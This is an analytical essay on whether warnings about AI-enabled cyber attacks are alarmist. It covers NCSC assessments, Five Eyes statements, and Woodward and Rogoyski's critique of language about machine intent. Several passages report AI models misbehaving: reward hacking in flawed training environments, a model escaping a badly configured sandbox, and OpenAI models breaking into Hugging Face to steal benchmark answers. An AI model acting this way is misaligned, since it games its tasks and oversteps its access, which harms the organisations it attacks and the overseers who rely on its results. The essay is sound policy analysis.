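Installing updates within hours is a lot to ask, and organisations are unlikely to try if they think the NCSC is exaggerating. People call a warning alarmist for at least three reasons:

- It overstates the size of the threat, say by predicting ten times as many attacks as happen.
- It overstates the certainty, presenting something that may happen as something that will.
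- It describes the threat in misleading language, for example by treating software as though it had plans of its own.

A warning can be alarmist in one way but not in others. A report that an AI "wanted" to escape may misleadingly describe a serious incident, and a forecast written in dry language can still be far too high.

### The reaction in January 2024

Lindy Cameron, the NCSC's chief executive in January 2024, called the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in the news release that accompanied the assessment. She meant that AI enhanced existing threats such as ransomware but would not transform the risks in the near term. The agency added that most ransomware incidents result from poor security habits rather than sophisticated techniques.

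The headline judgement is hard to fault for exaggerating the threat, because it gives no figure and even a small increase in attacks and their impact would make it true. Outside experts disagreed about it. In Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET said that the volume of AI-assisted phishing would "inevitably increase", while Kolochenko thought people were overestimating AI's effect. The magazine also noted that the NCSC had previously rejected "overt alarmism" on the subject.

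With hindsight, Cameron's phrase looks closer to an understatement. Anthropic detected the AI-run espionage campaign in September 2025, well within the two years the assessment covered. But the campaign broke into only a handful of organisations and did not transform the risk for everyone else.

The agency's publicity sounded more certain than its analysts were. The analysts judged it only "likely" that attackers' improved access would add to the global ransomware threat, which left a 25–45 per cent chance that they were wrong. The news release said flatly that it "will contribute". Computer Weekly used "will heighten" in its headline, although it kept the word "likely" in the line underneath.

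### What Woodward and Rogoyski call alarmist

In their September 2026 commentary, Woodward and Rogoyski call language that implies AI models have motive and intelligence "unhelpful and alarmist". They object to Anthropic's account of a model "willing" to take harmful actions, and more generally to discussion of what an AI "wants". They do not suggest that Anthropic made the incidents sound more serious than they were.

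In their August paper, Woodward and Rogoyski raise a different suspicion, that AI companies have a commercial reason to frighten people. They write that most of these companies carry more debt relative to income than would be acceptable in almost any other industry. None has a secure lead either, and they cite a leaked 2023 Google memo that described the leading developers as having "no moat" to keep rivals out. Under this pressure, they argue, companies mix frequent product releases with announcements that might be classed as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old name for marketing that works by making people anxious. These include announcements about the dangers of frontier AI, particularly in cyber security. Presumably Woodward and Rogoyski mean that a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling investors how capable it is.

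This is a reason to check the companies' claims, but not enough to dismiss them. Woodward and Rogoyski give no example of a warning that proved false, and they themselves rely on Anthropic's announcements to describe the espionage campaign and the flaws that the company's most advanced model found. Independent tests are better evidence, and AISI, which has no model to sell, has also found rapid progress.

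They treat the NCSC quite differently, using its March 2026 test as evidence and repeating its caveats. This suggests they find the agency measured, but that is an inference, since they never assess its tone and researchers often take figures from organisations whose rhetoric they dislike. They also wrote before the agency's stronger warnings of November and December.

The NCSC has financial interests too, which Woodward and Rogoyski do not discuss. In the January 2024 news release, the NCSC mentioned £2.6 billion of government spending on cyber security. Its November 2026 warning came with plans for a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, according to Martin. Neither announcement shows that the agency exaggerated. But anyone who discounts a company's warnings because it needs investors should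 at least consider whether the NCSC's need for funding influences its warnings.

### The argument about machine intent

Woodward and Rogoyski's objection to words like "wants" depends on an argument about what caused the incidents and who is responsible:

1. People set the incentives. Developers train models partly by giving them tasks in simulated environments and rewarding success. Anthropic admitted that it had been building these environments faster than it could check them, and that more than 10 per cent were flawed.
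2. The models followed those incentives. If a model can pass a flawed task by cheating, the reward teaches it to cheat.
3. The incentives are enough to explain the behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that the model wanted anything.
4. The fault therefore lies in how companies train and contain their models, and the companies have to correct it.

The best evidence for the second step is an experiment by Anthropic. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it showed that a model trained in environments that allow cheating can break out of a badly configured sandbox (an isolated test system) and potentially attack whatever is on the network. They also cite METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in an OpenAI benchmark could not be completed without unsanctioned methods. A model rewarded only for completing such a task cannot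 earn the reward legitimately.

Their August paper applies similar reasoning to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the press, by describing the models as having gone rogue, shifted responsibility away from the people who disabled safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Their Surrey colleague Daniel Gardham had made a similar point in July in *OpenAI cyber incident highlights need for stronger AI safeguards*. Gardham (2026) wrote that the incident was an important turning point but not evidence of "autonomous malicious intent". A commentary from the VCU Wilder School, a public affairs school in Virginia, said the security problem was a familiar one, which made OpenAI's failure "more damning" than if it had been unprecedented. Organisations already limit what each user and system can reach because they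 expect individual controls to fail.

The case for holding the companies responsible is strong. But Woodward and Rogoyski go too far when they write that the OpenAI models "did what they had been instructed to do". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports OpenAI as saying that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a benchmark. Nobody had instructed them to do that. Woodward and Rogoyski are more accurate a few lines later, when they explain that the models pursued the objective they were given by a route nobody had approved.

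They attribute this to a system that has no representation of what its operator intends, but they don't establish that. The cause matters because clearer instructions should help if a model doesn't know what its operators would object to, but may achieve very little if it can tell and does it anyway. Moonshot recommends something like clearer instructions for Kimi K3, and warns in the release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions for a user when a request is ambiguous.

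There is also a good objection to the third step. Describing a system by its apparent goals can help predict what it will do, without implying that it has feelings. A chess player may say that a computer "wants" to trade queens, and this helps in choosing the next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It can also help in containing an AI model. If a model escapes through a faulty network setting, an engineer who thinks only about the setting will repair it and stop there, while one who thinks of the model as trying to get a high score will expect it to look for another way out.

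METR uses this kind of language too. It wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, and The Decoder reports that one of its central questions is what "motives" drove the misbehaviour. METR also wants to know how training and deployment produced those motives. One can therefore talk about a model's motives and still hold its developer responsible, since the developer trained it. Woodward and Rogoyski slip into similar language themselves when they write that the attackers in the espionage campaign "deceived the model into believing" that it was doing defensive work.

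The best reply is that specialists and the public understand these words differently. An engineer who writes that a model was "willing" to cause harm may mean only that it did so in a certain share of tests. A newspaper reader can't know that and may imagine resentment or a secret plan. The word also makes the product sound at fault, which suits the company that made it. And a motive inferred from one incident explains nothing by itself, since "it broke in because it was willing to break in" only repeats what happened. Woodward and Rogoyski's criticism is therefore convincing for public statements, but it would be a bad rule for researchers, who need some way to describe what a model will probably try next.

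### Their support for slowing AI development

In the same commentary, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that companies are developing frontier AI at "breakneck speed" and poorly understand the systems they build. They welcome Anthropic's call for developers to slow down together in a way that others can verify, and say that this should require independent scrutiny of training. They would also welcome an international agreement, though they think a few braver companies may have to move first.

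This follows naturally from their account of the incidents. If flawed training environments taught models to cheat, and Anthropic was building those environments too fast to check them, then more time would help directly. A reader who believed the models had developed a will of their own might also want a slowdown, but would have less reason to think better checking would solve the problem.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

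On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning, which Richard Horne signed for the NCSC. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they anticipated that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that the timeline was "not years, it is months". Their advice to organisations was much less dramatic: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control of accounts and rehearse for a breach. They called these actions "not new" but "now urgent".

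Bruce Schneier thought the statement "more measured" than some of the "breathless headlines" about it. In Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, he points out that security professionals have given the same advice for years, and that a US Senate committee heard much of it in 1998. But he does not play down the danger, and writes that smaller open-source models, especially several working together, are just as good as those of the leading companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kimi K3's results in July.

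Schneier is right about the advice, but the forecast was less measured than the NCSC's 2024 assessment. The agency heads gave no probability and did not say what would count as a transformation. Three months later, Martin reported that the nature of the change was still unclear. The forecast has been more accurate about what AI can do. A little over five months after the statement, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's hardest test network.

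### How the NCSC's tone changed

In October 2026 the NCSC used "revolution", the word Cameron had rejected, to introduce a new AI chapter in its collection of research problems: "A revolution is underway at the intersection of AI and cyber security." This line introduced a research agenda, not an intelligence judgement, so it would be a mistake to read it as a formal reversal.

Horne's speech of 3 November was a clearer change. He warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin reported that he also told executives that if they failed to act, they would have to explain why there was no food on the shelves and the lights were off. But the annual review he was launching attributed the weaknesses AI was exposing to years of neglected maintenance. It also said that defenders would keep a "structural advantage", because they control the systems under attack, provided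 they invested enough to use it.

The review may even have been too cautious on one point. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the NCSC thought hostile groups were more likely to use AI to expand existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. The week before, governments and companies had rushed to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites depend on. This shows that AI can help find important new flaws, though it does not refute the NCSC's judgement about what hostile groups will mostly do.

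The NCSC's publicity again sounded more certain than its analysis. In its annual review, the agency described AI-powered ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure as only "highly likely", but the headline of its news release was "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

On 24 November the agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but added that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. It also told organisations to prepare for an attacker that "never gets tired of asking", according to Martin. The phrase compares software to a person, but it describes persistence and does not suggest a motive. Woodward and Rogoyski also call AI's searching "tireless".

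A week later the NCSC wrote of a "major step change". According to KBY Technologies, it told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should assume some old internet-facing systems might already be compromised. This is much stronger language than "evolutionary not revolutionary", but the agency also had much better evidence than in 2024, and it stated the limits of that evidence. The November warning described what attackers were doing, while the December one described what the newest models could do in a test, so treating them as a single warning would cause more alarm than either justifies.
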